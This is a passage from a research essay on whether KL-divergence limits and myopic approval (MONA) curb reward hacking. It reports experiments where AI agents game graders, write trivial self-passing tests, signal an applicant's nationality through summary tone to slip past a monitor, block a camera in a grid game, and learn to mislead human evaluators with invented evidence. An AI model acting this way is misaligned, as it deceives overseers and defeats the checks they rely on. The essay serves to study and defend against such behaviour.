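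A planner identical to the copy is only as dangerous as the copy, but one that searches for high ratings can be far more dangerous, because it can use all of its permitted divergence to make one of the copy's mistakes more likely. If the copy shut down the well in 0.5% of plans and this earned the best rating, a divergence limit of 5.3 nats would let the planner do it every time.

### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

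Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator makes some of these mistakes, so better training cannot remove them all. They also prove that a planner can use the remaining mistakes to earn almost the highest possible reward.

The ideal imitator is based on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that treats every computer program as a possible model of the engineers. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. The imitator raises the weights of programs that predict the engineers' actions well. No computer could run this method, but it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning.

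The proof uses an event that is easy to describe and has never happened, such as the reservoir falling below 10% for the first time. It goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the engineers.
2. Write a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens. From then on, the twin predicts that the engineers will do whatever earns nearly the maximum reward.
3. The twin needs extra code to describe the event and the reward, to set a target for the reward, and to search for a policy that reaches it. If this code takes Δ bits, the twin's starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
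4. Until the event, both programs make identical predictions, so no record of the engineers' behaviour can change the ratio of their weights.
5. Every program has such a twin. When the event happens, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, so the imitator gives at least that much probability to the reward-maximizing behaviour.
6. A planner that now switches to this behaviour has a divergence from the imitator of at most Δ · ln 2, or about 0.69Δ nats, however long it continues.

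If Δ were 20, the imitator would give the reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of about one in a million. The planner could then adopt that behaviour permanently with a divergence of about 14 nats, even though the engineers would never behave that way.

Collecting more records of the engineers hardly helps. As the town gains experience, the simplest event that has not yet happened there becomes more complex, so Δ grows. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

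If the extra code took 100 bytes, Δ would be 800 and the bound would be 555 nats, so the theorem doesn't show that 10 nats is too large an allowance. The worry is that the planner incurs this divergence only once. Over a million words, 555 nats averages 0.0006 nats per word, which a developer watching the average would hardly notice.

Two further conditions are that the planner is capable enough to find a policy with nearly maximal reward and that such policies are harmful. Cohen and colleagues think the second condition often holds for very capable agents, since the surest way to keep getting the highest reward may be to take control of whatever supplies it.

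### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They trained an agent built on the openly available model Mixtral-8x7B to play a teacher in a written conversation. The original Mixtral played the student and served as the base policy. Each time the student replied, a separate program rated how positive the reply was, and the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on that rating. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

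The researchers first tried a constant penalty on divergence at each token, as developers commonly do. They had difficulty setting its size, because either the agent found a strategy rewarding enough to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned much. They therefore designed a network whose total divergence over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit, and trained agents with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

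The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. An agent allowed 20 nats of divergence used much of it early in the conversation to establish a pattern of mutual silence. After a few empty messages, Mixtral itself was likely to produce more, so continuing the pattern added almost no divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. Agents allowed 10 nats could not make silence certain, but they used most of their divergence trying to do so.

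GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's teaching as better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agents' in 88.7%. When conversations were longer but the total divergence allowed was the same, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as in the shorter conversations and the 20-nat agents were silent more often, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

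In one transcript the student said, "I didn't want to bother you," and the teacher kept replying with empty messages. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data goes like this. If they are right, an agent within 10 nats of Mixtral was more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to predict.

The experiment supports part of the theory. A learned base policy gave too much probability to silence, a simple, inhuman pattern, and a planner exploited this. The experiment did not test the claim that nearly optimal policies are simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. The result was only bad teaching. The researchers discarded one of their four 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

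A participant in a forum discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, suggests that a KL penalty mostly keeps a model's sentences natural and does little to restrain its long-term plans. The water example fits this view. If the base policy leaves out the valve work in 1% of plans, a planner can leave it out every time with a divergence of only 4.6 nats, and the rest of a 50-page plan can read exactly as the engineers would have written it. A commenter on the paper by Cohen and colleagues suspected that strange outputs with a low divergence would look strange in summary. Developers could test this by comparing summaries of plans as well as their full text. Comparing summaries would help in the silent teacher example, but not in the water example if the one-page summary never mentions valves.

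### When a few errors are enormous

Even with a trustworthy base policy, a KL limit can fail if the score is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors get larger.

Suppose the town removes its 100-point limit on ratings, and the chance that the official overrates a plan by more than t points is 1/t³. For any large t, the planner can raise that chance to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 points (t × 10/t) to its average rating.

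| Size of the error, t | Probability under the base policy | Probability under the planner | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | about 10,000 |
| 1,000 points | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | about 100,000 |
| 10,000 points | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | about 1 million |

The planner gains the same 10 points in every row, but the KL divergence shrinks down the table. The same holds for numbers larger than 10, so the gain can be arbitrarily large while the divergence is arbitrarily close to zero. None of this gain need reflect better plans. The planner behaves like the base policy almost all the time and occasionally picks a plan with an absurdly high rating.

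Kwa and colleagues define the failure as a policy that earns an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base policy, which need not be a catastrophe in the everyday sense. But the same calculation applies to harm. If the harm done by the base policy's plans has a heavy tail, as losses from floods often do, then some policies with a tiny KL divergence from the base policy have an enormous expected harm. A planner would move towards those policies if the worst plans happened to score highly.

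Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. Suppose a plan's rating is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. With a divergence of 2 nats, the planner can raise the average rating by at most 2.8, and half of that increase is a gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on divergence makes the true value grow without limit.

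They then measured two reward models, which are trained to predict people's ratings, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, whereas the table shows huge gains with almost no divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out ones that the model overrates more.

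The assumption that errors are independent of a plan's quality is harder to defend. Suppose the official rates very good and very bad plans exactly, but makes large random errors about mediocre ones. The errors are light-tailed and average to zero at every level of quality, yet the highest ratings go to mediocre plans. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence like this explains why strong optimization reduced true quality in earlier experiments, even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

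Designers can avoid the heavy-tailed failure by limiting the range of the score, as the town does when it rates plans from 0 to 100. But a limit can cause harm. If a stock-trading agent's reward stops falling once losses reach a certain size, the agent has no reason to prefer a loss of that size to a ruinous one. Training also might not find the policies in the proof, which are only one of many families that earn high rewards.

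### From overoptimization curves to the 2026 experiments

The earlier experiments began with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which the gold scorer was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers trained smaller proxies on its choices between pairs of answers. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and initial models. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

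picking the best of n answers: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

Here a and b are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method and proxy. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, picking the best of n would give the largest gain at 4 nats and no gain at 16 nats. The researchers fitted the first curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. Proxies that were larger or had more training data allowed higher gold scores.

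Although these curves were regular, no single number of nats was safe for both methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than picking the best of n to reach the same stage of optimization. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. It had much the same effect as ending training early, though the researchers warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

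Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The gold judge, a large language model, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained a smaller judge on these scores, then used it to train a chatbot with 8 billion parameters. They tried KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. At every weight, the chatbot showed similar reward hacking, and its scores from the gold judge fell.

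Even the largest of these penalties was loose. By the formula for the best policy under a penalty, a weight of 0.1 lets the odds of giving one answer rather than another that scores one unit lower grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The training algorithm rescales the scores, so one unit is one standard deviation of the scores for the same request. The experiment is good evidence against penalties of this size, but weaker evidence against a strict limit on total divergence.

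A much stronger penalty can stop the hacking, but it can also keep the model from learning much of what the training was meant to teach. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a language model trained without a KL penalty exploited its grader in up to 49.8% of cases. A strong enough penalty reduced this to zero, but the model's accuracy stayed within 3 points of where it had started.

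Liu and colleagues also tried judges that reason before giving a score. Chatbots trained with these judges also earned very high scores from the gold judge, but they did so by learning to write answers that deceived it. The researchers discovered this only when they read the answers. The same answers deceived GPT-4.1, the judge in a well-known benchmark, where one small chatbot beat the comparison model about 90% of the time in creative writing. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't stop it.

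These chatbots had no KL penalty by default, so their behaviour doesn't show that a penalty fails. But it does weaken much of the evidence for every method in this debate, because researchers often use a stronger model's score in place of the truth, and a planner that deceives the stronger model will look like an improvement.

### Avoiding sharp peaks instead of distance

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to keep the score accurate without keeping the model close to its starting point. They argue that many hacks depend on very particular outputs. For example, one of their models learned to add extra brackets and formatting tags that confused its judge. A small change to such a model can lose most of the reward, so the hack sits on a sharp peak. They therefore trained models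 to maximize

average reward − γ · (steepness)²,

where steepness is the size of the gradient, which measures how quickly the average reward changes as training adjusts the model, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. This steers training towards broad, flat regions where nearby versions of the model earn similar rewards.

In one test, models solved primary-school maths problems while a language model judged the answers. The table shows how many test problems they really got right:

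| Method | Model with 0.5 billion parameters | Model with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Training the larger model with no penalty nearly destroyed its ability to solve the problems. The KL penalty prevented this and left the model much better at solving them than before training, so this penalty can be useful in practice. The gradient penalty did better still. It also beat the KL penalty at all three model sizes in a test of general instructions, although another language model judged the answers in that test.

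Ackermann and colleagues also tried a KL penalty whose reference point they regularly replaced with the current model. On a summarization task, this raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, which the ordinary penalty could not match at any weight. The improved model was free to drift steadily away from the original, so part of the benefit of a KL penalty may come from making training gentler and have little to do with staying close to what people would do.

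A gradient penalty would not protect the valves. The official overrates a plan without valve work however the AI words it, so the mistake covers a broad, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues saw no such case in their experiments, but they warn that the method could even encourage hacking if the score is wrong across broad regions.

### Two ways to repair the limit

Defenders of closeness can reply that these failures come from a poor choice of base policy or distance. Cohen and colleagues would change the base policy to the pessimistic imitator, which uses the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns. Even if a twin in the proof predicts that the engineers will shut down the well, the imitator gives the shutdown a probability of zero if an accurate model does. This solves the theoretical problem as long as the imitator keeps an accurate model, but nobody has a practical version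 for large language models.

The other repair is to measure distance by comparing how much time two policies spend in each situation, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for the insulin controller. In their traffic simulation, self-driving cars earned a high reward for average speed by blocking the ramps onto a motorway. Human drivers almost never stop there indefinitely, so this comparison would reveal the blocking even if each decision to wait looked ordinary.

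Nobody can calculate this distance exactly for a complex task, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network to predict which of the two policies produced a given situation. The higher the probability the network assigns to the new policy, the larger the penalty. They also prove that almost no limit on actions alone can guarantee an improvement over the base policy.

In a simulated pandemic, where an AI chose the level of lockdown, the base policy scored −12.26. The best limit on how far the AI's actions diverged from the base policy's gave −12.20, and the best limit on divergence in the situations it reached gave −10.24. Training on the true reward gave −2.65, so the limit on situations achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement. In a small game about watering tomatoes, the base policy scored 5.86, the usual KL limit on actions gave 6.33, and a chi-squared limit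 on situations and actions gave 9.17.

Comparing situations instead of actions cannot help the chatbots in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because the two comparisons give the same distance when a task consists of one request and one reply. It could help agents that take many steps. Kwa and colleagues point out that comparing situations with KL divergence still leaves the heavy-tailed problem. Chi-squared divergence handles that problem better. It grows down the table of rating errors while KL divergence shrinks, so limiting chi-squared divergence to 100 would rule out every row.

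*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested whether a limit on situations can separate good policies from hacks. For example, a safe base policy might earn 50 points, a better policy 60 at a distance of 2 from it, and a hack 100 at a distance of 4. The better policy beats the base policy only if the penalty is less than 5 points per unit of distance, but it beats the hack only if the penalty is more than 20, so no penalty makes it score highest.

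Opryshko and colleagues checked for this problem in four small games, using two kinds of distance and two ways of turning what agents learned into policies. In 9 of the 16 combinations, no penalty ranked the good policy first in any of the ten training runs. In two combinations, some penalty did so in all ten. The test compared three fixed policies and did not train new ones under the penalty, so training might have found a useful compromise. Still, the test shows that a better distance helps only when the good policy is closer to the base policy than the hack is, or when the hack earns little more than the good policy.

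Another follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argues that Laidlaw and colleagues' method optimizes one fixed proxy and has no strong guarantee for the many other proxies that would fit the same evidence. The method's guarantee also compares the planner with the base policy, so if that policy is a flawed copy of the engineers, the planner may improve on it and still do things the engineers never would.

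### The experiment that would settle the matter

The evidence so far shows that a KL limit loose enough to allow useful learning doesn't reliably keep harmful plans unlikely. It is still unknown whether a strict limit on total divergence could do so and still allow a worthwhile improvement. Cohen and colleagues set strict limits on the total but could only guess how often real people would behave like their silent teacher. Liu and colleagues varied the weight of a penalty, which does not fix the total.

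Researchers could answer the question by using a computer program as the trusted policy, in place of the town's engineers. They would know the program's probabilities exactly, and there would be a list of actions it never takes. They would train an ordinary imitator on the program's records and use it as the base policy. They would give a planner a flawed score and a fixed total allowance of divergence, say 1, 3, 10 or 30 nats, and put it in situations that the records do not cover. A simulator would record how often the planner took a forbidden action and how well the town's water system actually worked, so the results would not depend on a judge the planner could deceive.

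Comparing small and large versions of this experiment would show whether a KL limit is a sound safety method for ordinary learned base policies. It would be sound if some allowance made the town clearly better off than the imitator alone would, and forbidden actions stayed very rare with more capable planners and longer tasks. If every useful allowance also made forbidden actions common, and a hundred times as many records hardly helped, the theorem would describe real systems, and developers would need a different base policy or a different kind of limit.

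## Does foresighted approval prevent multi-step reward hacking?

MONA removes an AI's incentive to prepare a hack for later, without limiting how far the AI may move from a base policy. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three small tasks, each with a possible hack that required several steps.

In the discussion of the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah stressed that MONA and ordinary RL received identical feedback in all three main experiments. The only difference was whether training gave earlier steps credit for later rewards. Better supervision therefore can't explain MONA's results, and nobody had to detect a hack to prevent it.

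### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In one task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should return. It then wrote the program, which the researchers ran on those tests. The task represents work where people rely on an AI to help define success, such as research or a large software project.

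A fixed copy of Gemini rated the tests from 0 to 1. It checked that each input was valid and each output correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was the fraction of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test rating counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

Suppose the agent writes ten varied, correct tests and then a program that passes eight of them. Ignoring the length penalty, it earns 0.1 from the rating of its tests and 0.8 from the tests passed, for a total of 0.9. If it instead writes one trivial test ten times, the rating is still 0.1, but a trivial program passes every copy and the total is 1.1. Ordinary RL credits the test-writing step with the whole total, so it favours the trivial tests. MONA credits that step only with the rating, which is the same for both sets.

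Gemini was already good at such problems, so training would have had little to improve. The researchers therefore told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They trained it on 649 problems, with ten runs for each method, and measured its true performance with tests it had not written.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent wrote better programs, but their tests already differed. One problem was to capitalize the first and last letters of every word in a text. The ordinary RL agent tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested sentences.

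By about 500 steps, ordinary RL had produced a clear hack. Asked to sort a list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Ordinary RL ended with higher measured reward, but its programs did much worse on the separate tests.

The MONA agents also tried the easy tests during training but did not learn to prefer them. The rating did not reward thorough tests either. The original model's tests were usually correct but somewhat narrow, and MONA gave the agent no incentive to make them trivial, though it may have slightly favoured easy tests because they are easier to get right.

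MONA also did not prevent a single-step hack. In some cases the agent wrote a program that listed every test input and returned the expected answer for each. This did not increase the agent's overall reward, but only because of the penalty for long programs.

### Passing on an applicant's nationality

Another task tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash read an invented loan application and summarized the relevant facts, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on that summary. The designers wanted it to ignore nationality, so a second copy of Gemini read each summary and imposed a penalty of up to 1 for mentioning or hinting at nationality. The final decision earned 1 if it matched the correct label and −1 otherwise.

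The researchers made nationality a perfect guide to the label. Every Welsh applicant was to be accepted and every English applicant rejected. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the label only 70% of the time. An agent that relied on income and expenses could therefore average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4,

while one that secretly used nationality could average 1.

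The researchers ran each method five times. MONA scored about 0.4, roughly the best possible score without using nationality. Ordinary RL scored much higher, although the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 for both methods. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the label the same. The MONA agent's score hardly changed, but the ordinary RL agent's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality.

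The ordinary RL agent conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described the debt-to-income ratio as very low when the applicant was Welsh, but stressed how little money was left over when the applicant was English and otherwise identical. Some negative summaries focused on missing information, such as the applicant's credit history. The monitor checked for references to nationality and found none.

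A gloomy summary might lead any reader to reject an applicant, in which case the hack would need only one step. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and comparing its decisions with the agent's. Early in ordinary RL, the agent did little better than the untrained copy. Its advantage then grew, and the copy did worse with the later summaries. The agent apparently began with a tone that any reader would respond to, then developed signals that it could interpret better than others could.

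The near-zero penalties also limit what we can conclude from MONA's success. If almost every summary earns the same reward, the agent can learn almost nothing from training about how to write summaries. MONA probably left the summaries much as the original model wrote them and improved only the decisions. The experiment is good evidence that MONA removes the incentive to pass on nationality, but much weaker evidence that an overseer's approval can guide an AI through a long task, because approval gave the agent so little guidance here.

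Other researchers have reproduced the problem but not the remedy. *Do models say what they learn?* describes ordinary RL on a similar loan task with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller open model that gave its reasoning and recommendation in a single response. After training, about 99.5% of its recommendations followed nationality, which it never gave as a reason. When the researchers switched the nationality but kept the reasoning the model had written, about 85% of recommendations stayed the same. So most of nationality's influence passed through the wording of that reasoning, much as it did in Gemini's summaries.

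### Blocking a camera

The two language-model tasks had only two steps. To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, the small grid game in which Heath later tried learned approval. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. A camera ends the game when it sees a box enter the hole, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can deliver two boxes instead of the intended one.

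Suppose delivering one box takes 8 moves, while blocking the camera and delivering two boxes takes 20. The intended solution earns 0.92 points and the hack earns 1.80. The hack scores higher only if the agent counts rewards many moves ahead, because pushing a box in front of the camera earns no immediate reward.

The researchers based each move's approval on how well a policy that always delivered exactly one box would be expected to do afterwards. They computed the best behaviour for different optimization horizons, meaning the number of steps whose rewards the agent took into account. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent delivered one box. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more of the possible starting positions.

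Neural networks trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm showed the same difference, averaged over ten runs of each method. They learned to block the camera under ordinary RL and to deliver one box under MONA.

Approval guided the agent through a plan of many moves in this game. But the researchers could calculate that approval only because they already had a perfect solution to the game, and an official who had a perfect solution for the town's water programme would not need an AI to plan it.

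### Checking why MONA worked

An agent can avoid a hack because it never discovers one. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with a network that already blocked the camera every time. The agent stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it needed from scratch. They showed the best of three runs, but all three behaved similarly. This is some of the best evidence for MONA's explanation, because training removed a hack the agent had already learned.

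The researchers also added random errors to the approval, with a standard deviation of up to 0.9, almost as much as the reward for delivering a box. With larger errors, the one-step agent did the intended task less reliably. A longer horizon made up for some of this, and even with large errors there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking. The researchers could identify that horizon because they could see when the agent hacked, but designers who can't recognize a hack would have to guess.

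When the researchers removed approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but it avoided the hack better than an agent with very inaccurate approval. Very inaccurate approval can therefore be worse for safety than none, even though approval makes a short-sighted agent useful.

The safe horizon was also longer when the hack was harder. In another version of the game, the agent needed one, two or three partly transparent boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without learning to hack. Making the grid larger did not change the overall pattern. In a real task, designers would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon.

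In a further experiment on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues trained the summary-writing step with MONA, but this time based its approval on a simulated decision. A frozen model, which training did not change, read the summary and accepted or rejected the applicant. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary.

The hack returned even though the agent was still trained on each step using only that step's reward. The agent wrote positive summaries for Welsh applicants and negative ones for English applicants, and the frozen model decided accordingly. Changing an applicant's nationality now changed the decisions, which had not happened when a language model rated the summaries directly. The agent did not need to cooperate with its later self, because it could influence another model that completed the task.

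### An experiment that could not test MONA

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a task in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a private limit for every auction, and when it won, it earned the difference between its limit and the price. Each agent had the higher limit in half of the auctions. If they colluded, the one with the higher limit could win each auction for a penny, and both would do very well over the series.

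The researchers expected ordinary RL to produce this collusion and MONA to prevent it. During training, the ordinary RL agents explored several ways to collude. Some openly told each other their limits, while others signalled a high limit with an opening bid of 0.0001 and a low one with an opening bid of 0.01. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers suspected that the long episodes and training two agents at once made the collusion too hard to learn.

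Since ordinary RL never settled on the hack, MONA had nothing to prevent. The other three tasks were useful partly because the researchers had designed them so that hacking would appear and be easy to see. Those tasks show that MONA can stop hacks that ordinary RL learns, but not how often ordinary RL would learn such hacks in everyday work or how much hacking MONA would prevent there.

### Replacing perfect approval with a learned judge

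Camera Dropbox is also the only one of the three tasks for which the original team released code. Heath used the published data to confirm the contrast between ordinary RL and MONA. The table shows those results alongside the results of Heath's best agent trained on approval from learned classifiers.

| Training | Blocked the camera | Did the intended task | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
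| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | about 88% |

The figures for ordinary RL and exact approval come from the original team's data, so they confirm what that team reported but are not an independent replication of its training. The figures for learned approval come from Heath's own experiments, most of which used one run per setting.

The best agent used a classifier trained on 512 examples, and the agent itself was trained for only 1,536 steps of reinforcement learning. If each step is one move, that is about 31 games of the maximum length. The agent's average true score was −0.36. An agent that never delivered a box would score −0.5 from the penalty for moves alone, so this one had learned very little.

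The agent's hacking rate of zero would be no more reassuring if it were calculated only from games in which the agent delivered a box. A barely trained agent would probably learn to deliver one box before it learned to block the camera and deliver two, because delivering one is easier to discover. Heath says that longer training might produce a capable agent or bring the hacking back. Learned approval therefore remains essentially untested, although any practical use of MONA would depend on it.

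### A test on longer tasks

No larger or independent test of MONA on language-model agents appears to have been published by December 2026. The only language-model results come from the original team, on two-step tasks. In the discussion of the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah said the team had tried more realistic settings at the start but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step RL to work on language models. He expected this to have become easier, but the core team had moved on to other work, and he hoped others would take up the question.

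The main obstacle of early 2025 has largely gone, because developers now have agents that work for hours and often hack. Rogero's September 2026 survey still doesn't list MONA among its remedies, which include tests that are harder to exploit, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and "inoculation prompting". Inoculation prompting means telling a model during training that hacking is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to break instructions.

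A decisive experiment could use software projects that take an agent 50 or more steps. The researchers would plant a weakness that the agent could exploit only by combining several steps. For example, it might first change how the project stores test results, and much later write faulty code whose errors no longer appear in those results. The researchers would measure true success with tests on a separate machine that the agent could not reach. The overseers, either people or a weaker model, would know the project's purpose but not the weakness.

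The researchers would then compare four ways of choosing the agent's steps:

| Method | Basis for approving a step | Hacking expected if MONA's explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | Overseer's prediction | Frequent |
| MONA | Overseer's prediction | Rare |
| MONA | Result after a frozen model finishes the project | Frequent |
| No training; overseer picks from several suggested steps | Overseer's prediction | Rare |

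All the methods would start from the same model, and ordinary RL and MONA would receive the same rewards when approval came from predictions. If ordinary RL did not learn the hack, the researchers would have to change the task to avoid repeating the problem with the auctions. They would also run the MONA training again with a model that already used the hack, as the original team did in Camera Dropbox.

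Testing the untrained method in the last row would show whether MONA adds anything to the overseer's own judgement. A reader of the post asked about a similar comparison, in which the overseer model chooses every action. Shah replied that true performance had risen during MONA training in both language-model tasks, so the agents had learned something useful. But these results don't show how much approval alone can teach an agent, because some of the agents' feedback came from running programs or from the correct loan decisions, and the programming agent had begun with instructions to do badly.

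The experiment would need enough projects to detect rare hacks. If an agent completed 300 independent projects without hacking, the researchers could be 95% confident that its true hacking rate was below about 1%. They should count hacks among successful projects as well as among all attempts, so that an agent does not look safe just because it rarely finishes. They should also repeat the training several times with overseers of different ability, because one unusually good overseer could make the method look better than it is.

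MONA would pass if its agents rarely hacked and completed clearly more projects than the overseers could by choosing among an untrained model's suggestions. If the agents avoided the hack but completed few projects, the overseers' foresight would be too weak to train a useful agent. If the agents hacked often, researchers could check the approval records to see whether the overseers had been misled about particular steps or had approved each step because it looked like ordinary good work.

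## Can harm remain in plans that look ordinary?

A planner that stays close to familiar behaviour is unlikely to shut down the town's reserve well, because no engineer would do that. Staying close protects much less against harms that people often cause, fail to notice or never hear about. Foresighted approval has a similar weakness, since an overseer may approve a harmful step that looks like ordinary good work.

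### Harms that people already cause

Suppose the town is due to inspect the inside of its water tower. The inspection costs $40,000 and leaves some homes without water for a few hours. If nobody inspects the tower for years, rust can open a hole in its roof and let birds and dirty rain into the water. The official's one-page summary has no line for inspections. A plan that postpones the inspection has a lower cost and fewer hours without water on the summary, so the official rates it slightly higher.

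Engineers who are short of money put off such an inspection 30% of the time, and so does an AI that imitates them. A planner with a KL limit can put it off every time with a divergence of ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats. An agent trained with MONA learns to put it off because the official prefers the resulting figures.

Suppose that once in 10,000 plans the engineers would propose fitting microphones to the hydrants to listen for leaks. This would harm nobody, but proposing it every time would take 9.2 nats. A limit of 5 nats would rule that out and still let the planner put off every inspection. This illustrates the objection by Farquhar and colleagues that distance from a base policy does not measure danger. They add that designers can't easily choose how strict to make the limit if they can't tell when the planner is exploiting its score.

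The harm also depends on what happened in earlier years, because putting off a single inspection rarely matters. Even if the engineers forgot the previous year's decision each time, they would put the inspection off five years in a row only about once in 400 times. The planner could do so every time with a total divergence of 6 nats from the engineers' plans, and each year's plan would look like one the engineers often write.

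Defenders of closeness can answer that the town already lives with this risk. Cohen and colleagues ask only that the trusted people avoid the particular disasters at issue, and a rusty tower may not be one of them. This answer is fair for an AI that copies one town's engineers, but weaker for a planner that many towns share. If 500 towns were each due for an inspection, their engineers would put off about 150 of the inspections, while a planner that always prefers the better figures would put off all 500.

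Designers can also forbid particular harms, for example by requiring every plan to include the inspection. Farquhar and colleagues think such rules are sensible when people know which actions are risky, as when an AI manages a data centre's workload. But open-ended work usually allows many ways to reach the same result. The AI could satisfy the inspection rule by sending someone to look through the hatch for five minutes.

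### When approval rewards being convincing

An AI can get a better rating from the official by improving the plan or by improving its argument for the plan. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined which of these happens under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgements.

In one task, a language model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Each response was a single step with no later reward, so MONA would have offered no extra protection. For the passages, the researchers used two reward models that predicted people's judgements, one made for this task and one trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests,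 because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. They judged responses from before and after training without knowing which were which.

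| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong responses accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct responses barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

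Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more believable. The model's wrong programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which these programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

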